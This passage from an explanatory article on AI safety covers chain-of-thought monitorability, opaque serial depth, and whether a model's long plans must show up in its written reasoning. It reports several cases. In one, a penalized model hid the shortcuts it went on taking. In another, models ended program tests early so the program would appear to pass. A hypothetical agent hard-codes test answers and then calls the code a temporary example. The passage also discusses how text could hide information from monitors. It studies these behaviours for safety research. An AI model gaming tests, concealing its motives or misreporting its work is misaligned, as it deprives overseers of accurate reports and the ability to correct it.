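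Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's safety report. It was a small run that did not feed into any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to

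126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

The penalty seems to have changed what the model wrote without making it behave better. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the penalized run.

A model's written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Naru News describes a 2025 test by OpenAI in which models sometimes ended a program's tests early to make the program appear to pass. A monitor given only the models' actions caught 60% of these cases, while one also given their reasoning caught 95%.

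### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points where people can read the intermediate results. It extends circuit depth from a single forward pass to a whole system. In an ordinary transformer, the readable points are tokens, so opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

Consider the 40-layer model from earlier, with about 3,200 steps per pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can carry out a chain of up to about 3.2 million steps, but it has to produce a token at least once every 3,200 steps. If it instead fed its last hidden state back into the first layer 1,000 times, the whole chain could stay hidden, and its opaque serial depth would be

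1,000 × 3,200 = 3,200,000

Other changes to the architecture can greatly increase the depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a recurrent network, a layer can pass its state directly to the same layer at the next token. The longest hidden path then depends on the number of layers plus the number of tokens. With 40 layers and 30,000 tokens, it could run through 30,040 steps instead of 40. If a model can store hidden states in a permanent memory, process them later and store the results again, the number of layers and tokens no longer limits the depth.

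These calculations depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from Google, drafts a block of tokens all at once and revises it over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) estimates its opaque serial depth at 608,016 if nobody can read the intermediate drafts and the vectors passed along with them, and at 23,571 if people can. The corresponding ordinary Gemma model has a depth of 21,235 by the same method, so DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep under the first assumption and about equally deep under the second.

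Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for making this judgment before a model is trained. Roughly, they count tokens as readable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating material that people understand, and if nobody has since changed the model to treat them as another kind of data. Text still counts as readable if reinforcement learning later turns it into gibberish. The researchers accept this so that a developer can calculate the depth from the design alone. The depth therefore measures how often a model must pass its work through tokens, but not whether anyone will understand them.

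We can't tell from a model's depth how much hidden reasoning it actually does. Developers can train a model to do several written steps in one pass, so readers see less of the reasoning even though the depth is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring performance without written reasoning.

### Whether a long plan has to appear in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls written reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. Much of the hope rests on the idea that, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote it, "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". People sometimes infer from this that a model's long plans will be visible in what it writes. That inference has several steps:

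1. Without writing, a model can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps.
2. A long plan needs more steps than that.
3. Some intermediate results therefore have to pass through text.
4. A reader can understand those results.
5. Understanding them is enough to recognize the plan.

The first claim is true of ordinary transformers, and the third follows from the first two. The second is plausible for a new plan in which each decision depends on how the previous one turned out. Models that solve most competition problems with written steps fail about half of them without those steps, and the early decoding results suggest that models also depend on written steps for hard questions. But a plan that is long when written down doesn't always take many dependent steps to form. A model may have memorized much of it, or be able to work on several parts in parallel.

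OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their base model, the version before later training, has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation. Because lowering perplexity is a central aim of training, models can come to need less text for the same task even if their opaque serial depth stays the same.

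In September 2026, safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous best models. They think this may have contributed to a substantial fall in how well its reasoning can be monitored, but stress that the cause is unclear. Better prediction of text could also have contributed.

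The fourth claim has fairly good support for models up to 2025. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies of tasks that models could do only by writing out their reasoning. The models struggled to complete these tasks while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. However, a transformer can in principle encode information undetectably in ordinary-looking text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

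A model that can't control its written reasoning is unlikely to encode a plan in it by itself. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading reasoning models had little of this control. By November, OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase it. Control also varies between developers' models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on the test of this control than any current model. Following an instruction about how to write one's reasoning is still much easier than encoding a long plan in it.

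The fifth claim is the weakest. Suppose a programming agent can't get its code to work and instead returns the expected answers for the known tests. It might write "return 12 for the first input and 30 for the second" without stating that the purpose is to fool the grader. A careful reader could work out what is happening, but if the agent later describes the code as a temporary example, even that reader might accept the explanation.

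Leaving out a motive takes almost no hidden computation, because the model only has to avoid writing it down. Hiding an answer it already knows takes little more. A hidden search takes far more, since the model would have to compare several courses of action without writing down any intermediate results. A limit on serial depth makes such a search harder but doesn't stop a model from leaving out a motive. The experiments with hints and Google's accidental penalty show that models leave out things that influenced them, but not that the models were searching through plans while they wrote about something else.
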